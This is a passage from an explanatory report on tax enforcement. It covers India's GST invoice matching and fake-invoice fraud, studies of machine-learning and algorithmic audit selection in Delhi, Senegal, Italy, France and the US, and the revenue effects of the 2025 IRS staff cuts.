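| Transport permit | Before the lorry leaves | No permits for firms that have missed two summary returns in a row |
| Seller's statement | By the 11th of the next month | No filing until the previous month's summary return is in |
| Buyer's credit statement | On the 14th | The portal fills it in from sellers' statements |
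| Summary return and payment | By the 20th | No filing before the seller's statement, or without payment |

Since late 2024, buyers have been able to accept, reject or postpone each invoice a supplier reports. A factory can reject an invoice for steel it never ordered, but a factory that bought a false invoice will accept it.

### Why matching came in by stages

The original plan was stricter. Each month the buyer would have filed a list of purchases, and the portal would have compared it with the sellers' lists, invoice by invoice. If a claim still didn't match after both sides had a chance to correct it, the buyer would have had to repay the credit. This would have stopped buyers from claiming credit for tax that no seller had reported.

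The government suspended the plan in November 2017, four months after GST began. The portal was struggling with the volume of filings, and small firms found three linked returns a month too much. The summary return, meant as a stopgap, became permanent. It contained only totals, so for nearly two years the portal would accept claims for more credit than a firm's suppliers had reported.

In October 2019 the government began limiting the excess. A firm whose suppliers had reported 100,000 rupees of credit could claim at most 120,000. The ceiling fell to 110,000 in January 2020 and 105,000 in January 2021, and since January 2022 the firm has been able to claim only what its suppliers have reported. The gradual tightening gave firms time to press their suppliers to file.

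But a factory may have little influence over a dealer who forgets to file. In *Limits to VAT Self-Enforcement*, Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues (2025) tested reminders to pay on time in a randomised experiment in Delhi. The reminders raised compliance by 8% on average, but only firms with mostly compliant suppliers responded. The researchers attribute this to the money and effort it takes a firm to change a supplier's behaviour.

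### Automatic notices and blocked credits

The portal sends a firm a notice if its summary return shows much less tax than its sales statement, or claims much more credit than its credit statement shows. The firm has seven days to pay or explain. If it does neither, the portal blocks its next sales statement, and its customers get no credit for what they buy from it. The firm may soon lose customers, which puts pressure on it before any official has looked at the case.

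Officials have a separate power to freeze credits already in a firm's account if they have reason to believe the credits are fraudulent. The freeze can last up to a year. Officials decide each firm's case individually and must record their reasons.

*Enhancing Revenue Collection Capacity through Automation* (Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an automatic block that began in August 2021. Until then, a seller could file the statement that gave customers their credits without ever filing the return that required payment. The block stopped any firm with two months of unpaid returns from filing the statement. Using tax records from Delhi, the researchers identified firms that had issued far more credit than their payments supported. These firms were about 0.3% of taxpayers but accounted for 60% of the excess credits.

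The block didn't persuade these firms to pay. Some stopped filing, as one would expect of firms that existed to sell invoices. Over the next eight months, their customers' net tax payments rose by 5%. The customers didn't find other suppliers to replace the lost purchases, and their own sales showed no clear fall, which suggests that the purchases had been fake.

The researchers estimate the gain in Delhi at 1.6 to 5.4 billion rupees a year, or 2 to 5% of suspected evasion. That is worthwhile for a rule that needs almost no staff, but it is small, mainly because only 12 to 14% of the excess credits came from firms that had skipped the payment return. The rest came from firms that had filed it with a lower sales figure. Since the July 2025 tax period, the portal has closed much of that gap by copying the tax on sales from the seller's statement into the payment return and locking it.

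A new fake-invoice firm can still file one month's sales statement, pass tax credits to its customers and vanish before its tax payment is due six to nine days later.

### What officers detected

TaxGuru's *Evasion of GST Input Tax Credit* (2026) reproduces the finance ministry's answer to a question in Parliament in July 2026. The answer covers false-credit cases that central government officers detected.

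| Year to March | Cases | False credits (billion rupees) | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9,190 | 364 | 182 |
| 2025 | 15,283 | 588 | 178 |
| 2026 | 30,162 | 748 | 358 |

The number of cases doubled in the last year, but Gujarat and Maharashtra account for the whole increase, in both cases and money. The total for the rest of the country fell slightly. Gujarat alone went from 3,281 cases to 12,511. A change in how officers there searched for fraud, or counted it, could explain this as easily as a rise in fraud, so the doubling of cases doesn't show that fraud doubled.

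State officers also detect false credits. Deccan Herald's *Central, state GST officers detect 25,009 fake firms* reports that central and state officers together found 25,009 fake firms and 615 billion rupees of false credit, and made 168 arrests, in the year to March 2025. The later count for central officers alone has ten more arrests, so the figures were probably revised or the two counts use different definitions.

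The government recovers little of this money. Between April and October 2024, officers detected 351 billion rupees of suspected false credits, blocked 54 billion and recovered 11 billion, or 3% of the amount detected, according to Daily Excelsior's *GST officers detect Rs 35,132 cr ITC evasion* (2024). Deccan Herald's article reports 19 billion "recovered by way of blocking" for the full year. This is probably the money recovered rather than the amount blocked, because officers had already blocked 54 billion by October, and 19 billion is also about 3% of the credits detected that year.

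Blocking a credit before a customer uses it saves revenue. Once the customer has used it, officials have to recover the tax from them, because the firm that issued the invoice usually has no assets.

### Registering as somebody else

Fraudsters need a supply of new firms, and they often register them in other people's names. Applicants for GST registration give a PAN (the income tax number) and usually an Aadhaar number (India's biometric identity number). For years, they could confirm the Aadhaar number with a one-time password sent to a phone. This showed that the applicant controlled the phone, but the phone might not belong to the person named on the form.

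Moneylife's *Rs645 Crore GST ITC Scam* (2025) reports that officers traced false credits of 6.45 billion rupees to 229 dummy firms allegedly controlled by one group in Delhi. According to TaxGuru, the officers' searches found 44 digital signatures, more than 200 cheque books and 162 mobile phones suspected of receiving one-time passwords.

Some fake firms got GST registrations without being checked. Delhi received more than 140,000 applications in 2022–23 and approved nearly 50,000 by default because officials hadn't finished the checks in time, according to Taxo's *How GST registration cell is thwarting fake companies* (2023). Delhi then set up a central office to handle applications.

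As part of the national response, biometric Aadhaar checks now cover the whole country, and applicants who don't use Aadhaar have to visit a service centre, where staff photograph them and check their documents. Analysts also look for firms that share a bank account, phone number or internet address. Agrawal describes a tool that compares photographs to find the same face under several identities, but its results are only advisory and the officer makes the decision.

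In two national drives in 2023 and 2024, officials visited the premises of suspicious firms. Software had flagged about 69,000 registrations for the first drive, and about 17,000 turned out to be fake, according to Business Standard's *A quarter of 69,000 suspected GST accounts fake, reveals CBIC drive*. Automatically cancelling every flagged registration would have included about 52,000 that the drive did not find to be fake.

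Officers detected 5,699 registrations on forged PAN and Aadhaar cards in the year to March 2024, 3,977 the next year and 1,517 the year after. The biometric checks may explain some of this fall. But the average false credit per registration rose from about 26 million rupees to 66 million. Detections also picked up late in the last year. The Week's *Govt detects 489 fake GST registrations involving forged PAN Aadhaar in Apr-Oct* (2025) covers the first seven months, which produced only a third of the year's total. Biometric checks also can't stop someone who is paid to register a firm in their own name and hand the passwords to a gang.

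Fraudsters also fake transport records. In November 2026, police in Meerut arrested an alleged member of a gang that had used bogus e-way bills to support false credits, according to Rediff's *Key Member Of Multi-Crore GST Fraud Gang Busted In Meerut* (2026). The tax authority's software looks for e-way bills with implausible routes, travel times or trip counts, and analysts can check new firms' bills against vehicle registrations and road-toll records. Roadside inspections still matter. Officials in Punjab stopped one vehicle on 30 September 2026 and uncovered 62 linked firms and an alleged fraud of 4.3 billion rupees, according to Rediff's *Punjab Cracks Down On Massive GST Evasion Racket* (2026).

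### A model that found fake firms but not revenue

Some fake-invoice firms file every return, so neither matching nor blocking stops them. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) gives the example of a phone maker that sells phones to households for 90 dollars but reports 40 dollars of this as a sale to a fake firm. The fake firm reports a sale of 41 dollars to a copper producer and pays tax on its margin of one dollar. The copper producer deducts the 41 dollars from its own taxable sales.

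All the returns match, but the state collects tax on 50 dollars instead of 90. In effect, the fraudsters have sold the copper producer the credit that households can't use.

Fake firms have tiny profit margins and often trade with other firms whose margins are also tiny. Mahajan and his colleagues trained a machine-learning model on several years of Delhi's returns under the VAT that came before GST. The model learned what the firms already caught by inspectors had in common, then scored the rest by how closely they resembled them. Inspectors could then visit the addresses of the most suspicious firms. Until then, the tax department had chosen its visits by untested rules of thumb and had recorded only the firms whose registrations it cancelled, so nobody knew how often a visit found anything.

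The missing records also made the model harder to train. If inspectors had never caught a firm, it might be honest, or they might never have visited it. Based on simulations with past data, the researchers expected at least 75% of the 400 most suspicious firms to be fake.

*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) compares suspicious firms that inspectors visited, acting on the model's predictions, with a randomly chosen group that they didn't visit. The model was accurate in the field as well as in simulation, and many of the firms it picked didn't exist. Yet the inspections led to no significant increase in cancelled registrations or in tax recovered.

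IGC's *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (2026), a guide from a research centre on economic growth, places the study in Delhi. Barwahwala and colleagues say only that it took place in an Indian state, and they had also planned to work with Punjab. The guide estimates that using the model could have recovered $15 million to $40 million a year.

Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons for the disappointing result. One is selection bias. A model trained on firms that inspectors have already caught tends to find more firms like them, and the department might have cancelled many of those registrations anyway. The other is that the model fitted badly into the department's procedures. The guide adds that inspection teams lacked the resources to act on what they found. An inspector who finds an empty room at a firm's address still has to get the registration cancelled, and then someone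 has to trace the firm's customers, assess the tax they avoided and collect it.

The automatic block was a crude rule that covered only a small part of the fraud, but it took effect before customers received their credits and needed no follow-up. The model could detect far subtler fraud, but all the work of recovering the money came afterwards.

### Assessment by officials the taxpayer never meets

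India's income tax department has tried to change how officials work rather than replace them. Under "faceless" assessment, which began in 2019 and in 2020 became the normal procedure for examining returns, an official still decides the case, but the taxpayer doesn't learn who it is. The government wanted to end the private meetings at which officials could ask for bribes or threaten people.

Software selects a return for examination, and a national centre sends the taxpayer a notice. An automated system then assigns the case to a team that may be anywhere in India. The taxpayer uploads documents to a portal, and all messages go through the centre. Other teams can verify facts, give legal or technical advice and review the draft decision. Officials whom the taxpayer can identify still handle international tax cases and cases that follow a search of someone's premises.

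Anonymity makes bribes harder to arrange, but it also makes it difficult for taxpayers to explain a complicated business. If a scrap dealer has large cash deposits and handwritten purchase records, a local official could visit the yard, while an official 1,500 kilometres away sees only scanned pages and may not know how the local trade works.

The courts soon had to deal with assessments in which officials had ignored the taxpayer's right to respond. Some officials issued a final assessment without first sending the required draft, and others gave people very little time to reply or ignored requests for a hearing. In June 2021, the Delhi High Court set aside an assessment because the taxpayer had asked for a hearing and not received one. Other high courts ruled similarly, often sending the case back for officials to decide again.

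The original law made an assessment void if it broke the faceless procedure, as these errors did. Parliament repealed that provision in 2022, with effect from April 2021. It also required officials to grant a video hearing to taxpayers who ask for one when they face a higher assessment.

A second dispute concerned who could reopen old assessments. Local officials kept sending reopening notices under their own names after the government had created a faceless procedure for issuing them. The Bombay High Court ruled in May 2024 that only the faceless system could issue the notices, which put many of them in doubt. In October the Delhi High Court ruled that local officials could issue them too. The government's finance bill of February 2026 proposed to settle the dispute retroactively in the local officials' favour.

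## Can software choose and carry out tax audits?

The machine-learning model in Delhi identified fake firms accurately, but the inspections it led to did not clearly raise revenue. Choosing whom to audit is only the first step. If a tax authority picks the bakery, someone has to check its invoices and bank statements against its returns, and may also have to establish facts that the documents don't show, such as whether the baker sells bread for cash at a weekend market. If the baker disputes the result, the authority has to defend it in court. Software already does much of the choosing and a growing part of the checking.

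### Learning from past audits

A model for choosing audits is trained on completed audits, much as Delhi's model was trained on the fake firms that inspectors had caught. Each record contains the figures the taxpayer reported and the extra tax the auditor found. If auditors tended to find more extra tax at cafés with low profits and few card payments, for example, the model would give such cafés high scores.

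But the records cover only taxpayers someone chose to audit, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 cafés report a profit margin of 5%, and inspectors audit ten of them after tip-offs from former staff. Eight of the ten are cheating. The tip-offs aren't in the data, so the model estimates that 80% of cafés with a 5% margin cheat. If 12 of the other 90 are also cheating, the true rate is 20%.

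The data can also mislead in the other direction. If inspectors have never audited a dentist, the model may give dentists low scores. If inspectors then use those scores to choose the next audits, nobody will find out whether the scores were right.

Random audits avoid this problem, but they use up auditors' time. *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, describes a 2022 trial in which the French tax authority audited 539 randomly chosen firms. Auditors corrected the tax of 23.7% of them, compared with 33.6% of the firms they had targeted in the usual way. The average correction was 17,592 euros, compared with 131,700 euros for targeted firms. The usual targeting clearly works, and the authority hasn't repeated the trial because it doesn't want to tie up staff on audits that raise so little.

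### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field test in which tax inspectors selected half of Senegal's annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring formula selected the other half.

The inspectors chose audits better than the formula did. Staff were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's audits, which detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' choices. The formula's audits were also less cost-effective and didn't reduce corruption. In an earlier version of the study, Bachas and colleagues estimated that the formula's audits detected 89% less evasion, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

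The researchers think the inspectors did better because they had expertise, the task was complex and the data were poor. An inspector may know that a restaurant is full every night, which a tax return doesn't show. A better formula might not have helped much, since the researchers calculate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. IGC's *Intelligent taxation and AI* puts more weight on the audits that never took place. Inspectors may have been slower to start cases they hadn't picked themselves.

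Algorithms did better in Senegal on the narrower task of property tax. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found that simple rules were more accurate than officials' judgement. They attribute the officials' errors to limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. It is easier to predict a house's value from its size and location than to predict a firm's hidden profit from the profit it reports.

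The most favourable result comes from Italy. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the country's records of sole traders' tax returns and audits, with a method designed to account for officials having selected the cases. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by their model would raise detected evasion by as much as 39%, and the evaded tax that taxpayers pay back by 29%.

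Italy's model would keep 90% of the officials' choices, whereas Senegal's formula replaced half. An estimate from past records also assumes that auditors would pursue the computer's cases as thoroughly as their own, but auditors in Senegal pursued them less thoroughly.

A model may help most when an inspector can check its prediction on the spot. IGC describes a risk model for Paraguay's customs service that raises the share of inspections that find fraud from 18% to 73%, while cutting the number of full inspections by about 70%. Officials who used to find 18 frauds in 100 inspections would find about 22 in 30. The gain is mostly time saved for inspectors and importers.

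### France's audits by data mining

France uses data mining to choose audits on a large scale. About 30 people in a central unit run software that compares returns with other data. If someone sells a house, for example, the software compares the declared price with an estimate based on the house's size and location. Every quarter, the unit sends lists of anomalies to local offices, where staff decide which ones to audit.

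| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining's share of business audits | 56% | 57.3% |
| Data mining's share of audits of individuals | 40.3% | 63.1% |
| Tax and penalties from these audits | 2.1 billion euros | 2.8 billion euros |
| Share of all tax and penalties from audits | 13.8% | About 16% |

The 2025 amounts come from DGFiP's *Bilan du contrôle fiscal* (2026), the French tax authority's yearly account of its audits. In 2023, according to the Cour des comptes, 44% of audits came from data mining, but they brought in less than a seventh of the money. They averaged 3,473 euros each, compared with 16,676 euros for audits chosen by local staff. Mathilde Feld, a deputy who examined the subject for the Assemblée nationale in July 2026, cites this gap to argue that AI should choose no more than 50% of audits.

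The comparison is somewhat biased against the software. Most of its cases are desk checks of a single item, and its lists don't go to the directorate that audits the largest firms. Without that directorate's audits, the average for locally chosen cases falls to 13,056 euros. The figures also count a case under data mining only if no official had already opened it.

The amount raised per hour would be a better measure. On the 2023 averages, a data-mining audit raises as much per hour as a locally chosen one if it takes about a fifth of the time, or a bit over a quarter if the largest firms are excluded. That seems possible for a desk check, but the authority doesn't record how long each kind of case takes.

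Data mining works best on errors defined by a clear rule. When the software flagged a possible mistake in a particular tax break for rented housing, auditors corrected the return 93% of the time, compared with 65% for income tax as a whole. The software did worse on inheritance tax, partly because it lacked information that notaries held. For example, it might flag a missing declaration after a death even though the couple's marriage contract left everything to the surviving spouse, who owed no tax.

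Five remote centres now handle simple cases for individual taxpayers across France, using information from AI. They closed 29,704 cases in 2025 and raised 84.5 million euros, or about 2,800 euros per case. These are probably the audits that software is closest to doing alone.

### What a model looks for

A selection model also needs a target, and the choice of target can matter as much as the model's accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods on about 148 million returns, mainly for 2014, and checked their method against records in which some of the taxpayers had stated their race.

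Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers that the IRS pays through the tax system. Even among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Its main programme for auditing claimants looked for people who had claimed too much credit rather than people who had paid too little tax.

Suppose a builder hides so much income that he appears poor enough for the credit. He receives 3,000 dollars of credit he isn't entitled to and evades 9,000 dollars of tax. A second taxpayer wrongly claims 4,000 dollars of credit for a nephew who lives elsewhere. A model that selects taxpayers by excess credit alone picks the second taxpayer, while one that selects by excess credit plus unpaid tax picks the builder.

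Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants with the most hidden business income were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often seemed to break the rules about which children a taxpayer may claim. Using nearly 72,000 random audits, they simulated a model that selected returns by their estimated total unpaid tax. It would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than other claimants and found more unpaid tax with the same number of audits.

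The target doesn't explain the whole gap. Black claimants were audited more often than their excess claims would justify, possibly because the data on who a child lives with were less informative for them. The more productive audits would also cost more. The IRS can ask by post for proof about a child and usually refuses the credit if nobody replies, but finding a builder's hidden income takes an examiner more work.

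### Why audits of high earners take so much work

That extra work can raise more than it costs. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the IRS's internal accounts and audit records for tax years 2010 to 2014 to measure the return on audits. On average, a dollar spent on audits initially raised $2.17. An additional dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth by income eventually raised more than $12, compared with $5 for those with below-median incomes.

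Most of the 12 dollars arrives later, because people who have been audited pay more tax in the following years. Boning and colleagues estimate from randomly selected audits that this later revenue is at least three times the initial revenue. An audit that initially raises 3 dollars for each dollar it costs would therefore raise about 12 in all. The estimate is for somewhat more auditing than the IRS did in those years, so a much larger programme might run out of such productive cases.

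Auditing high earners takes more labour because their income is harder to trace and value. In the United States, a partnership generally passes its profit to its partners instead of paying income tax itself. Some of those partners may also be partnerships. If a partnership sells a building, the auditor may have to trace the profit through several layers of partnerships and, at each layer, read the agreement that divides it.

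Valuation raises a different difficulty. If the owner of a family firm gives a fifth of it to the children, the shares may have no market price. One expert may value them at 2 million dollars and another at 5 million, without either making an arithmetic error.

Multinationals also set prices for sales between their own companies. Suppose a French company pays its Irish sister company 10 million euros a year to use a brand, when an unrelated firm would pay 4 million. The French company's profit is 6 million too low, and at a tax rate of 25% France loses 1.5 million euros. The invoice matches the payment, so the auditor has to show what an unrelated firm would have paid. According to DGFiP, such prices account for two-thirds of the corrections from its international audits.

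AI could save auditors a lot of labour. A language model can read hundreds of partnership agreements, chart who owns what and search for comparable deals. But it can't settle which of two reasonable valuations is right, and the taxpayer can use the same model to defend the lower one.

### Language models inside tax authorities

Tax authorities mostly use language models for reading, writing and answering questions. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations*, an OECD presentation (Stenbøg, 2026), lists drafting and summarising, personal guidance for taxpayers and help with filing among the growing uses. Authorities also use AI to extract information from paper records and to look for evasion in images. Each of these uses is part of an audit or a service to taxpayers, not a complete audit.

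Chatbots handle many more people. The IGC reports that the British tax authority's digital assistant had 5.48 million interactions in 2024, and that 62% of them didn't go on to a human adviser. Presumably some of those people got an answer and others gave up.

The IRS has quickly expanded its use of AI, from 10 active uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS had withheld 65 from public reporting because they were too sensitive or were still research and development. By September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and hadn't yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

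According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the Treasury's inspector general found that the IRS's selection models had led to a high percentage of audits that changed nothing. The inspector general recommended using the results of finished audits to improve AI selection. This would help correct the models' mistakes, but the IRS would still have results only for the returns it had chosen to audit.

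US Treasury leaders expect AI to help offset staff cuts and improve collection, according to TIGTA (2025), the same inspector general. But GAO warned that the loss of staff, together with the lack of a plan to close gaps in AI skills, made the IRS's AI projects more likely to fail, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

### Where skill isn't the obstacle

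Better models would help with some parts of an audit more than others.

| Task | What software can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to audit | Score every return | Unrepresentative past audits; laws that require a human decision |
| Check documents | Compare figures, read contracts, draft questions | Missing or false documents |
| Establish other facts | Analyse photographs and outside data | Access to premises, goods and witnesses |
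| Defend the result | Find precedents and draft arguments | Legal authority to act for the state |

Checking documents is the task that current AI is best suited to do without an auditor. IGC cites a study of Uganda's VAT data in which buyers and sellers reported different amounts in 79% of monthly comparisons, and the tax authority hadn't noticed. Finding those mismatches doesn't require a language model, but one could read the contracts behind the invoices and write to both firms for an explanation.

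Software can also find some taxable property in aerial photographs. In 2022 the French tax authority used it on photographs of nine départements and found 20,000 undeclared swimming pools. An official checked each apparent pool and asked the owner about it before sending a tax bill. The pools added 4.4 million euros a year in tax, plus 5.7 million for earlier years, but the authority had originally hoped for 130 million from the project.

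Some evidence, such as papers in a locked filing cabinet, doesn't appear in photographs, and software can't enter a building to find it. French tax officials can search homes and offices for documents and computers, but only with a judge's permission and a police officer present. They searched 466 places in 2023. Software can help prepare the request to the judge and read the files that officials bring back.

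Other evidence comes from people who know about the fraud. Between 2018 and 2022, France paid 13 informants 3.9 million euros for information that led to 125 million euros in tax and penalties. A model could read such tips, but it would still depend on informants choosing to send them.

Legal limits apply even where software is technically capable and has the data. Under French constitutional case law, a data match can be only one element in a decision and can't establish fraud by itself. France's highest administrative court has also rejected profiling that leads automatically to an audit. A state could change such limits, and German law already lets software issue assessments in simple cases.

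In court, the authority needs evidence, not just a high risk score. If the bakery scores high because it resembles 50 dishonest bakeries, that is a good reason to visit it but doesn't prove that the baker hid income. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that taxpayers must be able to see the documents an authority considered when making its decision. Software could draft much of the authority's case, but a lawyer or official still has to answer for it. The judges who annulled India's faceless assessments also expected officials to hear the taxpayer's side.

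Few audits reach court. In 2025, 50.9% of French audits ended with the taxpayer accepting the result, and courts decided 3,291 tax disputes. The tax authority won at least part of its case in 93% of those disputes. People may accept automated audits just as readily when the sums are small and the evidence is clear, but a multinational facing a large bill has a strong reason to challenge the result.

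### Taxpayers can use AI too

Elzayn and colleagues report that more than 95% of Americans prepare their returns with a professional or with guided tax software. A language model could also help people answer audit letters, which poorer taxpayers often have to do without help. It could explain what the IRS wants and draft a reply, so fewer people would fail to respond and lose a credit they were entitled to.

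The same model could help a rich taxpayer use complicated legal arrangements to avoid tax. Until now, mainly people who could afford expensive advisers have found it worthwhile to set up layers of partnerships. If AI makes this cheap, a successful dentist might set up three layers, and an auditor would have to examine them all. Taxpayers could also use AI to contest small bills that they would once have paid. Even a tax authority with good AI might need more staff for hearings and disputes.

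AI makes it easier for a dishonest taxpayer to produce false records that agree with each other. It can write a contract, a delivery note and a year of emails to support an invoice for flour that never existed. It can't easily create the matching entry in a bank's own records, or produce the flour for an inspector to see in the storeroom. Evidence from third parties and visits to premises may therefore become more valuable.

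Taxpayers could also use AI to avoid selection. If a café owner learns that the authority audits cafés with profit margins below 8%, the owner can hide slightly less income and report 8.5%. The IRS keeps its selection methods secret to prevent this, but advisers who see many clients' returns could use AI to work out what attracts audits. Adjusting a return doesn't lower the chance of a random audit, so an authority that still does some random audits can catch cheats who have learned to avoid selection by its model.

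## What happened to US revenue when the tax agency lost a quarter of its staff?

If tax collection is mostly automated, a tax authority that suddenly loses staff should keep most of its revenue. Recent staff losses at the IRS are an unplanned test of this. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, began pushing federal employees to leave. The *Snapshot Report* (2026) by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, counts 31,273 departures from the agency between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of its workforce. After about 2,000 new hires, the net fall was 28%.

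More than two-thirds of those who left had accepted offers to resign and stay on full pay for several months, so the IRS had limited control over which skills it lost. It lost a third of its revenue agents, who carry out audits, and 29% of its computer staff.

### Record receipts, fewer audits

The inspector general published the revenue results in August 2026. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) gives the main figures by fiscal year, which ends in September. Enforcement revenue is money obtained through audits, notices and debt collection.

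| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Enforcement revenue (billion dollars) | 86.1 | 98.7 | 93.8 |
| – from debt collection | 69.8 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| – from audits | 7.1 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| – from appeals and document matching | 9.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

By 10 January 2026 the audit and collection staff had shrunk to 17,517, 36% below the 2024 figure.

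Total receipts still rose 4.2% in fiscal 2025, to a record $5.3 trillion. Enforcement revenue was 1.8% of the total, and audit revenue was about 0.12%. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less than the year before, while personal income tax brought in $232 billion more, according to *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* (Bramwell, 2026). Receipts would still have set a record if audits had brought in nothing and taxpayers had otherwise paid the same.

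The 35% fall in audit revenue looks large partly because 2024 was an unusually good year. The IRS had hired thousands of people with money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and audit revenue rose 41% that year. Compared with 2023, when the IRS had slightly more audit and collection staff than at the end of 2025, the fall was about 8%.

New audits fell too. The division that deals with small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening them from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year, because it didn't know what staff it would have. Across the agency, new audits of individuals fell 30%. Audits of people who reported more than $400,000 of income fell from about 58,000 to 43,000.

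Most of the fall in new partnership audits came before the staff cuts. The number dropped from 6,709 in 2023 to 2,285 in 2024, while the IRS was still hiring, and then to 1,589 in 2025. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) links this 76% fall to the loss of auditors, but the inspector general also blames a reorganisation and delays in training.

### Why debt collection held up

Suppose a plumber files a return that shows $8,000 of tax but pays only $3,000. The return establishes the debt, so a computer can send a bill for $5,000, then a reminder, then a warning that the IRS may take the money from the plumber's bank account. If the plumber pays after the second letter, no official has had to look at the case. But if the plumber also earned $20,000 in cash and left it off the return, the computer can't bill the tax on it until somebody finds the income.

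The IRS stopped sending several kinds of automated notice during the pandemic and restarted them in February 2024. Revenue from such notices rose nearly 12% in that fiscal year. In fiscal 2025 the IRS also sent 3.2 million notices to people who hadn't filed a return, after sending none in 2023. It was therefore sending far more automated letters just as its staff left. Some of the money was probably a one-off gain from debts that had built up during the pause.

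The Automated Collection System, which is staffed by people despite its name, brought in $14.1 billion in 2025 with 2,857 employees, up from $12.7 billion with 4,828 employees a year earlier. Revenue per employee rose 88% on these figures, but this overstates the gain in productivity. Staff were counted at the end of the year, and many of those who left had spent part of the year collecting money. The inspector general warns against treating the rise as a simple gain in productivity.

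Notices also address only a small part of the tax gap, because they cover debts the agency already knows about. Of the $696 billion gap projected for 2022, $94 billion was tax people had reported but not paid on time. Another $539 billion was tax they hadn't reported on their returns.

### Why record receipts don't settle the question

Receipts mostly follow the economy and tax law, so they can rise even while people become less honest. A rise therefore doesn't show that tax officials hardly matter. Suppose taxpayers owe $100 and voluntarily pay $85. The next year their incomes grow and they owe $105, but they pay only 84% of it. Receipts still rise, to $88.20. Nationally, that one-point fall in compliance would cost the government about $60 billion a year, more than nine times what audits brought in during 2025.

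The timing also hides much of any effect. Most people had to file their 2024 returns by April 2025, the month the IRS made the larger of its two main resignation offers. They had earned the income, and in many cases arranged their finances, before anyone knew how many auditors would leave. The 2025 returns, which most people filed in early 2026, were the first they prepared after the cuts. Even then, few taxpayers could have known how far audits had fallen, because the inspector general's figures didn't come out until August.

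Audit revenue also lags, because an audit can take years. Much of the audit revenue in fiscal 2025 came from cases that auditors had opened before the cuts. The IRS will lose revenue later from the audits it didn't open in 2025. Its extra enforcement funding also ran out in December 2025, and it expected to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal 2026, down from $7.2 billion.

Deterrence may also fade slowly because sole traders with cash income, who have the most to gain from the loss of auditors, may find out about it only gradually, from an adviser or from getting away with a small omission. Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor and former Treasury official, compares auditors to police who make drivers slow down, according to NPR, but drivers don't all speed up as soon as they stop seeing patrol cars.

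The agency's slower staff decline in the 2010s offers some reassurance, because the tax system didn't collapse. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower government debt, reports that the extra tax from audits fell from $63 billion in 2010 to $32 billion in 2018, adjusted for inflation. The workforce fell to 73,000 in 2017, about the same as now. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general calls the present headcount "consistent with historical staffing". But the recent cuts were much faster and took many experienced people. The official estimates also don't show that compliance held up after the earlier cuts, because the projection for 2022 reused compliance rates from audits of 2014–2016 returns.

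### Estimates of lost deterrence

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, has estimated the cost of IRS cuts several times. Its results depend heavily on how taxpayers respond.

| Year of estimate | Jobs lost | Ten-year loss if taxpayers behave as before | Ten-year loss if compliance weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22,000 | $198 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| 2025 | 43,000 | $286 billion | – |
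| 2025 | About 50,000 | $350 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| 2026 | About 28,000 | – | $598 billion |

The last figure is $643 billion in lost revenue minus $45 billion in saved costs. Both amounts come from The Fiscal Times' *A Diminished IRS May Be Costing the US BIllions* (2026).

For a cut of 22,000 jobs, allowing for weaker compliance makes the estimated loss nearly ten times as large. The 2026 estimate also allows for weaker compliance and covers more departures, but it is less than a third of $1.9 trillion, presumably because the researchers now assume a much milder response from taxpayers. Nobody has measured the actual response to these cuts, so the estimates are better as a guide to how much revenue is at risk than as forecasts.

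The newest estimate is also compatible with record receipts, because ordinary economic growth could outweigh the loss. A loss of $643 billion over ten years averages $64 billion a year, or about 1.2% of receipts in fiscal 2025.

The way staff left may have made the damage worse. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, expects the IRS to give up its least productive enforcement first when it loses funding (*How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues*). But the people who accept resignation offers may be the ones with the best prospects elsewhere. An economist writing in the Center for American Progress' *The Fiscal Impact of IRS Staffing Cuts* thought that Yale's 2025 estimates might be too low. That economist had earlier worked with Sarin on a study that found that investing $100 billion in the agency could bring in over $1 trillion, so this opinion isn't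 entirely independent.

### What the Treasury says, and the newest figures

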